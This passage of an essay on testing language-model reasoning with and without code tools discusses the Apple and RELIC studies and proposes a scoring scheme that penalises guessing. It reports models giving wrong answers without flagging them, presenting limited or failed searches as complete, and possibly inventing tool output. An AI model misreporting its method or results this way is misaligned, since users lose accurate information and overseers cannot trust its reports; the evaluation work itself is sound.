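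In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University credits much of the success of the best systems to conventional software that guides and checks the model. He is more interested in explaining what a model achieves without that software. In the same article, Tal Linzen, who co-wrote the RELIC paper, says he wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whatever people call it. A model that runs a parser could meet that standard, so his remark does not rule out tools.

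OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck rejects Apple's findings with an argument that does not involve tools. He told Quanta Magazine that the findings came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. The article gives no figures to support this claim. Rerunning Apple's puzzles without tools would test it, and Bubeck agrees that revisiting them would be interesting.

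The third question gets the least attention, although the idea of "quiet quitting" depends on it. When Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It gave the correct algorithm, then produced a wrong list of moves in the required format. Chan considers it good judgement not to work through the moves. It may have been, but the model should have left out the list or marked it as unreliable. A program that extracted only the list would record an ordinary failure, even though the full response shows that the model had not worked out the moves.

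Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that falling token counts mean the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish, but token counts alone cannot establish this. If the models did recognise it, their failure to tell the user is worse, because the user needed that information.

Lawsen complains that Apple's scoring penalised models for correctly recognising unsolvable crossings. He gives no example of a model doing this, and o4-mini's mistaken claims of impossibility show that such answers need checking too. A test should score a claim that no solution exists, which requires a proof, differently from a report that the model did not find one.

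### A combined test

A combined test could use newly generated RELIC grammars and give each model the same strings under three conditions: without code, with code available, and with an instruction to use code. Comparing scores without code to scores with the instruction would show how much code helps. A gap between having code available and being instructed to use it would show how often the model fails to use a tool that would have helped.

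The model could answer "yes" with a derivation that a program can check, "no" with a statement that its search was complete, or "undecided" with an optional guess. If it answers "no" without running code, the test could require the full CYK table, which has only 55 entries for a string of ten symbols. If it ran code, a grader could check the log to see whether the search had finished.

Some runs should include a fault, such as a program that times out halfway through the search. If the model then answers "no" and describes the search as complete, its report is false even if the answer happens to be right. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found a similar error in competition mathematics, where models sometimes treated a limited search as a proof. Other runs could mention a parser that does not exist, to see whether the model invents its output.

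The scoring has to make declining better than guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "undecided" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. A model that is right with probability p then earns an average of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points per answer, so answering pays only when p is above 75%. A coin flip loses 1 point on average. With o3's class-balanced accuracy of 70.4% on RELIC, a model that answered every question on a balanced test would average −0.18, less than if it had declined them all. The prompt should state these rules, since a model that doesn't know the penalty has no reason to avoid guessing.

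A model that always declined to answer would score 0 despite being useless, so the results should also give the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those. A separate score should measure whether the model described its method truthfully. Otherwise, a lucky guess presented as a completed search would earn full marks.

The same models could then attempt a task that no program can solve, such as translating a rare language from a grammar book, and fluent speakers could judge the results. If scores with code predicted translation quality as well as scores without code, there would be little reason to forbid code when using grammar recognition as a proxy. If the scores without code predicted it better, even after accounting for general ability, testing without tools would be worthwhile even though users rarely face that restriction. No published study seems to have made this comparison.
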